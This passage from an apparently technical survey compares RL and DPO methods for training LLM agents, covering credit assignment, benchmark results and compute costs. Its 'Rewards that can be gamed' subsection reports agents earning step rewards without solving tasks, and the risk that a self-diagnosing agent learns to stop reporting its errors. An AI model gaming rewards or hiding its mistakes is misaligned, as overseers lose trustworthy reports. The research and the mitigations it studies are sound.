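| RLOO | 100 | 56.6% | 74.0% |
| RLOO, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 100 | 56.8% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 30 | 44.8% | 76.7% |
| DAPO | 100 | 66.0% | 76.6% |

GRPO's row shows the checkpoint at step 30 because its reward and calculator use collapsed soon afterwards. Xu and Wang blame the combination of dividing by each group's standard deviation, which can be unstable, and keeping groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, but it replaces these uniform groups, which made up 61% of those it sampled, so the division alone can't be the cause. Uniform groups have advantages of zero, so they can't push the model in a wrong direction, but they make updates noisier by leaving fewer useful groups in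 each batch.

The runs also differed in other ways that could matter as much. The GRPO run sampled from only the 20 most likely tokens at a low temperature, which makes attempts more alike, while the other methods sampled from the model's full distribution. GRPO also had a limit of five calculator calls instead of ten. Its KL coefficient was 0.01, ten times the others', so a stronger KL penalty is not enough to prevent a collapse. Feng and colleagues used the same coefficient in their stable runs on WebShop and ALFWorld.

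Vanishing importance ratios can't have caused this collapse, because the trainer made only one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1. Displacement remains a possible cause, but Xu and Wang did not measure the probability of correct answers. LLDS could not have helped. With one update per batch, the trainer calculates the loss on the same model that produced the attempts, so the LLDS term is always zero.

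## Penalising the faulty step and not the whole attempt

A failed search attempt often begins with a good search, yet GRPO penalises that search as heavily as the wrong answer. Several newer methods try to find the faulty step and put most of the penalty on it.

### One wrong step out of ten

Suppose a shopping agent makes four ten-step attempts at a task. Two succeed and receive a reward of 1. The other two receive 0 because of the same mistake. In both, the agent finds the right hoodie in the first six steps, selects "medium" instead of the requested "large" in the seventh, and selects the colour, checks the price and buys in the last three.

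A simple step-scoring method might give the wrong step −1 and every other step 0, then normalise these scores over all 40 steps. In each failed attempt, the pushes on the log-probability of each step are:

| Step | DPO on whole attempts | GRPO | Step scores alone | GRPO plus step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (correct) | −0.05 | −1.00 | +0.23 | −0.77 |
| 7 (wrong size) | −0.05 | −1.00 | −4.36 | −5.36 |
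| 8–10 (correct) | −0.05 | −1.00 | +0.23 | −0.77 |

The DPO column is for the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$. Its scale differs from GRPO's, so values should only be compared within a column. GRPO puts 10% of the attempt's penalty on the wrong step, and adding step scores raises this to 44%. The correct steps still lose some probability because the failed attempt keeps its negative advantage.

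The other attempts can cancel some of the misplaced blame. If the successful attempt in a DPO pair made the same first six choices, the upward and downward pushes on those steps cancel exactly. The pushes on the last three steps cancel only partly, because the two attempts take those steps with different sizes selected. If the successful attempt comes from an expert who reached the hoodie by another route, as it might in ETO, little of the blame cancels.

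### A separate reward for each turn

PPO can use step labels without changing its formulas, because its advantage already adds up rewards from different points in the attempt. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, compared three kinds of reward: the outcome alone, the outcome plus intermediate rewards merged into one number at the end, and a separate reward at the end of each turn. They use the name MT-PPO for PPO with a separate reward for each turn.

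Their cleanest test is Sokoban with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images. The game itself supplies the labels, with much the same rewards as in *RAGEN* for solving the puzzle and placing boxes. There is also 0.5 for a correctly formatted response. The percentages of puzzles solved were:

| Reward | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Merged at the end | 25.8 | 50.8 |
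| Separate for each turn | – | 65.6 |

Extra information raised PPO's success by 12.5 points, and giving each reward at the right turn added another 14.8. Merging the rewards into one total wrongly credits later moves with rewards from earlier ones. If a good early move earns 1 and the next move ruins the puzzle, the total still credits the second move with that 1. An accurate critic would subtract it, but doesn't need to when the rewards are kept separate.

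The gain was much smaller on search questions with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, was given the correct answer and judged each turn. A correctly formatted search that returned useful information earned a reward of 0.3 on the first search, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third. MT-PPO averaged 0.447 over seven question sets, compared with 0.432 for outcome-only PPO and 0.351 for outcome-only GRPO.

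The PPO and GRPO figures come from the published *Search-R1* models, and another team has since reached 0.433 with GRPO without turn rewards. MT-PPO's large lead over GRPO is therefore weak evidence for turn rewards. Part of its small lead over PPO may come from formatting, which the judge also rewarded. MT-PPO's output had the right format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for PPO.

GRPO is harder to adapt because a fair comparison of actions needs several attempts from the same state. Wei and colleagues sampled a new group at every turn, but this makes the number of attempts grow exponentially with the number of turns. With eight samples per turn, a four-turn task needs 512 attempts. They tested this version only on two-turn tasks, where it answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with merged rewards.

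### FAULT: learning to diagnose one's own mistakes

FAULT gets its labels from the model it is training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, tested it with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, reads the untrained agent's attempts. It names each error, the step where it happened and an exact quote from that step. The agent then learns to write such diagnoses by supervised fine-tuning.
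2. During reinforcement learning, the agent diagnoses its own finished attempts. A program discards any error whose quote does not match the cited step.
3. A regression compares successes and failures at the same task and gives each type of error a price, which is higher if the error is more strongly associated with failure.
4. Each attempt gets a total penalty, which the trainer divides among the faulty steps in proportion to their prices. If the total is 3 and two steps contain errors priced at 1 and 0.5, they get penalties of 2 and 1.

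The trainer then compares each step with other steps from the same task and, like GiGPO, with other steps from the same state. The regression measures only association, so an error might get a large penalty because it tends to occur in attempts that were already failing.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much blame each method gave to valid actions in ALFWorld that returned "Nothing happens". In failed attempts, FAULT gave these useless actions 3.67 times an even share of the blame, while GRPO gave them 0.48 times and GiGPO 0.57 times.

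GRPO's figure is below 1, the value expected from spreading penalties evenly, because the reward also deducted 0.1 for invalid actions. When every attempt in a group failed, this deduction was GRPO's only source of penalties, so useless but valid actions received none. GRPO did better than FAULT on invalid actions, always giving its largest penalty to one of them, while FAULT did so 48.6% of the time.

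FAULT also learns from groups in which every attempt gets the same result, because the diagnoses still differ. It found a usable difference in 95% of groups, compared with 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO. The results with Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| GiGPO | 73.9 | 68.5 | 40.8 |
| GRPO after diagnosis training | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
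| GiGPO after diagnosis training | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

On ALFWorld, FAULT leads ordinary GRPO by 41.7 points, but more than half of that lead comes from the fine-tuning on diagnoses, since GRPO gained 22.3 points when it started from the fine-tuned model. When GiGPO starts from the same model, FAULT leads it by 10.4 points. FAULT's 5-point lead on WebShop is harder to interpret, because only FAULT trained on a reward with partial credit.

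FAULT did worse on search questions than both methods that shared its starting point. Search attempts last at most four steps, compared with 30 in ALFWorld, so an outcome reward already comes within a few steps of the mistake.

### Retries inherit the penalty

An agent may notice its mistake and try again. If the whole attempt still fails, GRPO penalises the recovery as well as the mistake. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this in models that solve mathematics problems by running code.

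The study uses a version of GRPO that counts an attempt's reward once for each of its turns before calculating the average. Suppose three of four attempts succeed, each in two turns, with one tool call and then an answer. The fourth takes six turns, making five calls, some of them retries, and then answering wrongly. The successes and the failure each account for six turns, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If each call is 50 tokens long, tool calls get a total of +150 from the successes and −250 from the failure, which is a net penalty even though most attempts succeeded.

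In general, this happens whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. In the experiments, models were more likely to call the tool again after a failed call, and all four models tested made more retries in wrong attempts. A retry that ran correctly received the same penalty as the error it repaired. Averaging the loss over tokens made the problem worse by giving long attempts more weight, and it turned a net reward for tool calls into a net penalty in 73.6% of batches.

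With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The net penalty does not fully explain this decline, because every next action after a failed call has a poor chance of success, and penalties that fall equally on all of them cancel out on average.

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), provides more direct evidence. It has three parts:

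- **A shift in the advantages.** If tool-call tokens have a negative average advantage, TACA raises them all by the same amount until the average is zero. In the example, the average is −0.25, so calls in successful attempts get +1.25 and calls in the failed one get −0.75.
- **A comparison with direct answers.** If attempts with tools did better on a question than attempts without, TACA makes the decision to call a tool more likely, and otherwise less likely.
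- **Replay.** The model also imitates tool calls from earlier successful attempts.

None of this requires step labels, since a program can recognise a tool call from its format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, TACA averaged 33.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.6% for GRPO. Without the shift, TACA averaged 30.3%, so the net penalty probably did some harm. With the 3B model, TACA scored 43.5% and GRPO 39.9%.

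The 1.5B model trained with TACA also completed 67.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8% with GRPO and 65.0% with GiGPO. The GRPO and GiGPO scores match those Feng and colleagues had published, so the three methods may not have been trained under the same conditions.

TACA reduces the penalty on a successful retry in a failed attempt but does not remove it. It corrects the average for tool calls as a class and does not identify which call was at fault.

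### iStar: DPO as a source of step scores

DPO can also supply the step scores for a policy-gradient method. In iStar, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, a second language model $\pi_\phi$ learns to score steps while the agent trains. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task.
2. The trainer pairs successful attempts with failed ones and updates the scoring model with DPO on whole attempts. The reference policy is the agent as it was when it made them.
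3. Each step gets the score $r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \big( \pi_\phi(a_t|s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t) \big)$.
4. The trainer normalises these scores over all steps in the group and adds them to the advantage of the whole attempt.

With $\beta = 0.05$, a step scores −0.035 if the scoring model assigns it half the probability that the agent did. Normalisation then puts these scores on the same scale as the outcome advantages.

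The scores can distinguish between steps, even though the only labels are success and failure, because of the cancellation shown in the hoodie example. When a step occurs equally often in successes and failures, the increases and decreases in its probability tend to cancel, whereas a step that occurs mostly in failures becomes less likely. Liu and colleagues show that the loss is equivalent to learning a reward for each step from preferences between attempts. But the loss depends only on each attempt's total, and many ways of dividing that total between steps fit a single pair equally well, so the scores become informative only after many pairs.

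With Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, and a version of it that reads images on Sokoban, the percentages of tasks completed were:

| Training | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2 ± 4.5 | – |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between runs, but its lead on Sokoban is clearer. The scores also work where GiGPO can't, in open conversation, because they do not require the same state to occur twice. In the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, the social benchmark, iStar raised Llama-3.1-8B's goal score with GPT-4o as the other speaker from 6.68 with GRPO to 7.16, on a scale from 0 to 10.

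### Preferences between single actions

#### The expert's action against the model's own

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares two actions from the same state, whereas ETO compares whole attempts, whose actions come from different states. At each step of an expert's attempt, the model proposes four next actions. The trainer discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. Because both actions in a pair come from the same state, the constant $Z(s)$ from DPO's derivation cancels exactly. The environment never has to run, because the proposed actions are not carried out.

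In Agentic-DPO, the expert supplies all the labels, and any action that differs from the expert's counts as wrong. If two searches would work equally well, Agentic-DPO still penalises the one the expert did not make.

The method adds a supervised term on the expert's action. It also rewrites the same choice in several formats so that the model does not learn to prefer a format. Chen and Yuille trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer by calling a shop's tools. The success rates, with standard deviations over three random seeds, were:

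| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 21.7 ± 2.2 |
| The same, with several formats | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 |
| ETO | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 20.9 ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

At 9B, the extra formats account for only about 2 points of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and the preferences account for most of the rest. On StableToolBench, a test of tool calls, the extra formats produced most of the 2B model's gain. They raised its score from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method raised it to 90.9%.

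The supervised term was essential there. Without it, the 2B model scored 72.5%, below ETO's 85.3%. Pairing actions from the same state does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement.

#### The point where two attempts diverge

A preference pair can also come from the agent's own attempts. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) looks for the turn at which a successful and a failed attempt at the same task take different actions. The successful attempt's action becomes the preferred one, and the failed attempt's action becomes the rejected one. In the hoodie example, this would pair "large" with "medium" and leave out the other nine steps.

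The agent was Qwen3.5-9B on tau2-bench, which has 375 customer-service tasks in four domains. Tang first added ToolGraph, a layer of hints and rules that helps the agent choose its next tool, and then trained with DPO on just 161 pairs. The average rewards were:

| Domain | Tasks | Untrained | ToolGraph | ToolGraph and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
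| Banking | 97 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| All, including telecom | 375 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.355 |

DPO's share of the gain is 0.017, or about six tasks, and comes mostly from the airline and retail domains. Telecom barely changed, staying between 0.465 and 0.480. In about half of the telecom attempts, the agent kept looking up phone lines until it ran out of steps and never acted. It needed to learn when to stop gathering information, and the preference pairs did not train that directly.

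The evidence for even this small gain is limited, because the pairs came from the test tasks and Tang picked the best of 16 DPO settings by their results on those tasks.

The point where two attempts diverge is also not always the mistake, because the agent may recover from an unusual action and fail later for another reason. Tang used the benchmark's labels of correct actions to remove pairs in which the rejected action was right or the successful attempt had already made an error. This removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail and 26% in airline.

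The rejected settings show likelihood displacement at work:

| Setting | Change in log-probability of preferred actions | DPO margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | +0.03 | 2.83 | Improved three domains |
| Longer training | −0.28 | 3.93 | Banking fell to 0.01 |
| Longer training, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | Forgot airline and retail skills |

The larger the margin, the worse the agent. A trainer who watched only the margin would have chosen the worst of these settings.

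### What step labels cost

Every method that identifies individual mistakes needs more than a success signal. MT-PPO's judge needs the correct answer, Agentic-DPO needs expert demonstrations, and Tang's filter needs a list of correct actions. FAULT needs a stronger model at the start, and iStar must train a second model throughout.

The labels are also often wrong. Before reinforcement learning, 81% of the errors that FAULT's agent reported were also errors by its teacher's labels, but the agent found only 56% of the teacher's errors. It placed the main error within two steps of the correct position 48% of the time. In 82 of 300 failed attempts from training, FAULT's largest penalty fell on the exact step that a separate judge labelled decisive, compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. That judge is also a language model, and when it labelled 48 attempts a second time, its two labels were within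 one step of each other in 75% of them.

One remedy is to test the judge's opinion. In PROVER, a method that Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a judge only picks out a few steps of a successful attempt that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the environment to just before and just after those steps and runs eight new attempts from each point. If two succeed from the earlier point and six from the later one, the steps get a bonus of 0.5. The average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions were:

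| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Judge's labels used directly | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Using the judge's labels directly gained almost nothing with the smaller model. On search questions, the new attempts confirmed 62.5% of the judge's suggestions, compared with 19.5% of steps picked at random. Some of these confirmations are still luck, because with eight attempts from each point, the later point will come out ahead 40% of the time even if the true chance of success is 50% at both. PROVER rewards good steps but does not single out bad ones, so it leaves the penalties in failed attempts unchanged.

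#### Rewards that can be gamed

A step reward gives the agent a goal other than success. Wei and colleagues also tried treating each turn as a separate training example with its own reward. The agent earned high turn rewards but answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when the same method used outcome rewards alone. In MT-PPO, removing the deduction for repeated searches led to excessive or erratic searching, while tripling it lowered accuracy.

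FAULT carries another risk because the agent reports its own errors and could learn to stop reporting them. The trainer therefore never uses reinforcement learning to update the text of the diagnoses. It also caps each penalty at 90% of the difference between success and failure, so that a clumsy success still scores higher than a failure.

Liu and colleagues got better results on WebShop when they calculated separate advantages from iStar's step scores and the outcome reward. Success was 89.1%, compared with 81.3% when they added the scores to the reward before calculating advantages, though each figure comes from a single run. They suggest that adding the scores first lets an agent earn credit for promising steps without finishing the task.

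### Does finer blame narrow the gap between DPO and GRPO?

On τ-bench, ETO trailed GRPO by about 3 points with the two smaller models and by 19 with the largest, while Agentic-DPO matched or slightly beat GRPO at every size. The 19-point gap exaggerates the usual difference because ETO's results with the largest model varied so much between runs.

Penalising individual steps may not explain all of Agentic-DPO's advantage. It also differs from ETO in using extra formats and in sampling new rejected actions as the model changes. The StableToolBench result without the supervised term suggests that training on same-state pairs alone could have done worse than ETO. GRPO might also have done better with larger groups. On StableToolBench it made only four attempts per task, and in many groups all four had the same result.

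FAULT and iStar show that GRPO also benefits from penalising individual steps, but none of these experiments compares step-level DPO with step-level GRPO on the same model. The nearest evidence is from SOTOPIA, where Liu and colleagues found that plain GRPO clearly beat DPO on whole conversations, even with fresh data. The same DPO objective was more useful for producing step scores for GRPO than for training the agent.

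Agentic-DPO is also limited to training on states that the expert visited, which better labels cannot change. A flawless demonstration never includes a state where the agent has selected the wrong size and has to notice and correct it. GRPO trains on such states whenever the agent reaches them, although it may penalise the correction if the attempt fails.

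## A research agent trained offline, and what each method costs

GRPO has to keep running the environment to train on states that the agent itself reaches. In a simulated shop this takes only computing time, but on the live web every search query also costs money. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained a research agent entirely offline, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on fixed data.

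### How OffSeeker made its pairs

OffSeeker starts from Qwen3-8B and can search the web, read pages, look up Wikipedia articles and run Python code. Its questions need many searches. One leads from a monster in one video game to a recipe in another, and the answer is "Sword in the Stone". The training went as follows:

1. A program used language models and web searches to write 66,000 such questions.
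2. Proprietary models answered them on the live web. Zhou and colleagues kept 33,000 trajectories that had correct answers and passed other quality checks, and fine-tuned the agent on them.
3. The fine-tuned agent made several attempts at each question, and another language model scored every attempt for logic, factual correctness and overall quality.
4. For each question, they paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gives up to four pairs. They kept a pair only if the preferred attempt had a strictly higher score, and ended up with about 21,000 pairs.
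5. They ran DPO on whole trajectories, with the fine-tuned agent as the reference policy.

ETO pairs an expert's success with the model's failure, so the two attempts can differ in style as well as quality. Here both attempts come from the same model, but both can be wrong, because only their scores matter.

The length of the DPO stage is unclear. Zhou and colleagues report one pass over the data with 512 pairs per update, which would give about 41 updates, but they also report using the model from update 200. Reaching that update would take nearly five passes.

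### How much came from DPO

The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained by online reinforcement learning. GAIA consists of general assistant tasks, BrowseComp and its Chinese version (ZH) of questions whose answers are hard to find, and HLE of expert-level questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, supervised only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
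| OffSeeker-8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor-32B, online | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, supervised only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker matches WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size, but the supervised version nearly matched it before DPO. DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points on the six benchmarks, or 2.2 on average. On GAIA, the gain is about four more correct answers out of 103. In a separate test of context lengths, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA with the longest window, so the test setup can change the score more than DPO did.

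The amount of supervised data had a larger effect on BrowseComp-ZH. With 2,000 demonstrations the agent scored 19.7, and with the full set 24.2.

OffSeeker beats WebExplorer, the online-trained agent of the same size, on three benchmarks and loses to it on three. Online training added far more to WebSailor-v2 than DPO added to OffSeeker, including 15.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH, but DeepDive-9B, another research agent, fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on that benchmark after online training. These agents differ in base model and data, and the comparison doesn't include a version of OffSeeker trained with GRPO from the same supervised model. The results therefore show that offline training can produce a good agent, but not that DPO is as good a final stage as GRPO.

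### The search bill

Zhou and colleagues also ran GRPO for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter agent to measure its cost. The searches cost about $350, at $1 per thousand. If each step covered 128 questions with eight attempts at each, the run made 51,200 attempts, with an average of about seven searches per attempt.

They count the search cost of their own offline training as zero, which leaves out the searches made to collect the data. Four attempts at each of at least 5,250 questions make at least 21,000 attempts, and 21,000 attempts at seven searches each would cost about 140 dollars. The 33,000 demonstrations also needed live searches, but an agent trained with GRPO would usually start from demonstrations too.

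The main advantage of offline data is that it can be reused. Zhou and colleagues chose their training settings by grid search, and they could try another DPO setting without the agent running any new searches. Trying ten settings for GRPO would cost $3,500 in agent searches.

Computing time probably costs more than the searches. Each GRPO step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs, so 50 steps took 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost at least three times as much as the searches.

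### Which models stay in memory

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts two models for offline DPO (the policy and the reference policy), three for DPO on fresh data (those two and a reward model) and four for PPO (those three and a critic). A reward model is a network that scores outputs. Agent tasks such as WebShop and AppWorld don't need a reward model because a program calculates the score.

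A model in training takes much more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records, while a frozen parameter needs 2. For a policy and critic of 7 billion parameters each, and a task scored by a program, this gives:

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory | Without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
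| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | 112 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference | 238 GB | 224 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | 112 GB |

Offline DPO can drop the reference policy from memory without changing the loss. Both the pairs and the reference policy are fixed, so the trainer can calculate the reference probabilities once and store them. PPO and GRPO generate new text throughout training, so they can drop the reference policy only by removing the KL penalty, as LOOP does.

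Removing the critic saves 47% of the memory in this example. That agrees with the usual claim that a critic doubles the memory and GRPO halves it again. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeats this claim without measuring it. But the table leaves out the memory for processing long texts and generating attempts, which all three methods need in some form.

The saving from removing the critic also depends on what kind of critic it is. Chen and colleagues list smaller alternatives to a full second model, including a smaller language model or a second set of LoRA weights on the same frozen base. The second set adds little memory but needs another full pass through the model for each update. The critic they chose for AppWorld has about 22 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the policy's 32 billion, so removing it saves almost no memory. With LoRA, the reference policy also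 takes little extra memory, because switching off the added weights restores the original model.

### Why removing the critic saves less than half the cost

A critic slows down updates but not rollouts, in which the agent attempts its tasks. Rollouts take up most of the time in agent training. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on Frozen Lake and ALFWorld and found that rollouts took over 70% of the total time.

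Suppose a GRPO run takes 100 hours, 70 of them on rollouts. Even if adding a critic doubled the other 30 hours, the run would take 130 hours, and removing the critic would save 23% of that.

The share is larger when the system generates new attempts while it updates the model. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) reports an 18-hour run of this kind, using a method without a critic. Policy updates took 10.2 hours, and waiting for rollouts and rewards took 7.5 hours. A critic that doubled the update time could add about 10 hours, so leaving it out would save at most 36% of the resulting 28 hours.

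Rollouts are slow partly because attempts vary widely in length. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, three quarters of the attempts finished within 30% of the rollout time, and many GPUs then sat idle until the slowest attempts ended. Chen and colleagues shortened this wait in LOOP by stopping each round once 90% of the attempts, including at least four per task, were complete.

Cutting off slow attempts can also remove useful penalties. Golubev and colleagues advise caution about discarding attempts that exceed the model's context length, because in their programming tasks the agent had often got stuck in a loop. If the trainer discards these attempts, the agent isn't penalised for looping and may do it more often.

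DAPO replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which further increases the compute needed for rollouts. In one of Gao and colleagues' DAPO runs, the number of attempts in a step reached 5.7 times the intended batch size. *DeltaTTG* (2026) reports that DAPO used 2.7 times as many GPU-hours as GRPO over 150 steps on ALFWorld. The extra compute can easily exceed what GRPO saves by having no critic.

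### Counting attempts in ALFWorld

In the ALFWorld experiment behind GiGPO, Feng and colleagues ran 128 attempts per iteration, with up to 50 steps in each, for 150 iterations. That is 19,200 attempts and at most 960,000 environment steps. The true number of steps is lower because successful attempts end early.

An offline set of pairs can be much cheaper. Song and colleagues' version of ALFWorld has 3,321 training tasks, and ETO samples one attempt at each per round. If all of these attempts failed and ran to the same 50-step limit, they would take 166,050 steps:

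| | Attempts | Environment steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO or PPO, 150 iterations | 19,200 | 960,000 |
| One failure per training task | 3,321 | 166,050 |

Online training therefore needs 5.8 times as many attempts, but the offline set also needs 3,321 expert successes to pair with the failures. Each further round of ETO adds 3,321 attempts, so six rounds would take more attempts than the online run.

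PPO and GRPO both make 128 attempts per iteration here. GRPO makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so it can train on at most 2,400 different tasks in the whole run. PPO runs 128 separate environments, so it could cover the full training set several times.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the main work took 363 seconds per iteration, or about 15 hours for the run. GiGPO's comparison of actions from the same state added only about half a second per iteration, so assigning blame more precisely need not take much longer.

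### Reported hardware and training times

Published costs range from tens to more than a thousand GPU-hours per run. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives figures for small models on ALFWorld, and *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) for an agent with 8 billion parameters. The GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time:

| Run | Model size | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
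|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, ALFWorld | 1.5B | 2 H100 | 15 | 30 |
| GRPO, ALFWorld (*From Imitation to Reward Discovery*) | 4B | 8 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Agent in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 8B | 4 H200 | 72 | 288 |
| LOOP, AppWorld | 32B | 16 H100 | 42 | 672 |
| GRPO test, web research (Zhou and colleagues) | 8B | 64 H20 | 17–25 | 1,070–1,600 |

These GPUs differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. LOOP's best run lasted about 90 rounds of up to 240 attempts each, a total close to that of the GiGPO run. LOOP used 22 times as many GPU-hours, with a model 21 times as large.

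#### A software-engineering agent

Golubev and colleagues' programming agent needed much more hardware. They trained all the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model on 16 machines with eight H200 GPUs each. They do not report how many hours the training took.

In the first stage, each iteration made ten attempts at each of 300 problems, with up to 40 turns per attempt. The second stage used 100 problems per iteration but allowed 80 turns. Over more than 100 iterations, this comes to at least 100,000 attempts, five times as many as in the ALFWorld run.

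Each attempt also needs its own sandbox with a copy of the code. Golubev and colleagues reserved half a processor core and 2 GiB of memory for each sandbox, so running 3,000 attempts at once would take 1,500 cores and about 6,000 GiB of memory. Their system waited for the slowest attempt to finish, and then for all the tests to finish, before it updated the model.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 11% to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

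### Costs outside the main run

Collecting demonstrations can take a large part of a small budget. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, generating 5,120 trajectories with a teacher model took 10.9 GPU-hours, more than a third as many as the complete GRPO run with the 4B model. Golubev and colleagues ran about 72,000 attempts to collect their fine-tuning data and kept only 9%.

For the rejection-sampling data on AppWorld, Chen and colleagues retried each of 90 tasks at 20 sampling temperatures until the model succeeded or eight hours had passed. They obtained successes for 1,613 of the 1,800 combinations of task and temperature. The other 187 therefore took about 1,500 hours of attempts, many of them presumably in parallel, and added no examples.

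Agentic-DPO also depends on expert demonstrations. Chen and Yuille call it low-cost because it never runs the environment during training, but this leaves out the cost of obtaining the demonstrations.

Judging attempts takes extra compute, even when a program does it. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times to exclude tasks with inconsistent results, which means at least 362,000 test runs for the 7,249 tasks they kept. *DeltaTTG* trains a separate model to score an agent's progress. Training took 10.45 GPU-hours, but the same model can score several agents.

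A critic needs its own preparation and tuning. On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues trained PPO's critic on 2,400 attempts, as many as LOOP makes in ten rounds, before they began to update the policy. Some of their runs also diverged while they were looking for a workable value of $\lambda$.

Training runs with GRPO and its variants can also fail. Halfway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates attempts. The new version excluded unlikely tokens by default, so the importance ratios no longer matched how the model had sampled its text. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, until the team restored the old settings. Those iterations alone would have used at least 5,000 attempts.

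Comparing methods multiplies all these resource requirements. The 132 training runs in *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) took 12,124 GPU-hours, or about 92 each. Testing the agents during training took an eighth of the total.

### Which costs grow with the number of turns

The weights of the policy, critic and reference policy take up the same memory however long an attempt is. Copying updated weights to the machines that generate attempts also takes the same time. An outcome reward is still one score per attempt, although a judge that reads the whole transcript has more text to process.

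Environment steps, searches and generated text grow roughly in proportion to the number of turns. The number of tokens the model processes as input can grow much faster, because it may have to reprocess the whole history at every turn. If it does, and each turn adds 500 tokens, it processes 7,500 tokens in total over five turns and 637,500 over 50 turns, 85 times as many.

Caching earlier calculations avoids most of this repetition. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it made rollouts up to 3.4 times faster when GPUs were scarce. Feng and colleagues instead show the model only the two most recent steps, so each turn takes about the same amount of computation.

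DPO needs the environment only during data collection, but its updates take more compute as trajectories get longer, because the trainer has to process two full trajectories for each pair. OffSeeker's supervised stage used trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, while its DPO stage had a limit of 48,000. The DPO stage therefore could not include the full text of the longest research attempts, where a mistake may be hardest to find.

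## Models trained on single answers and then asked to revise

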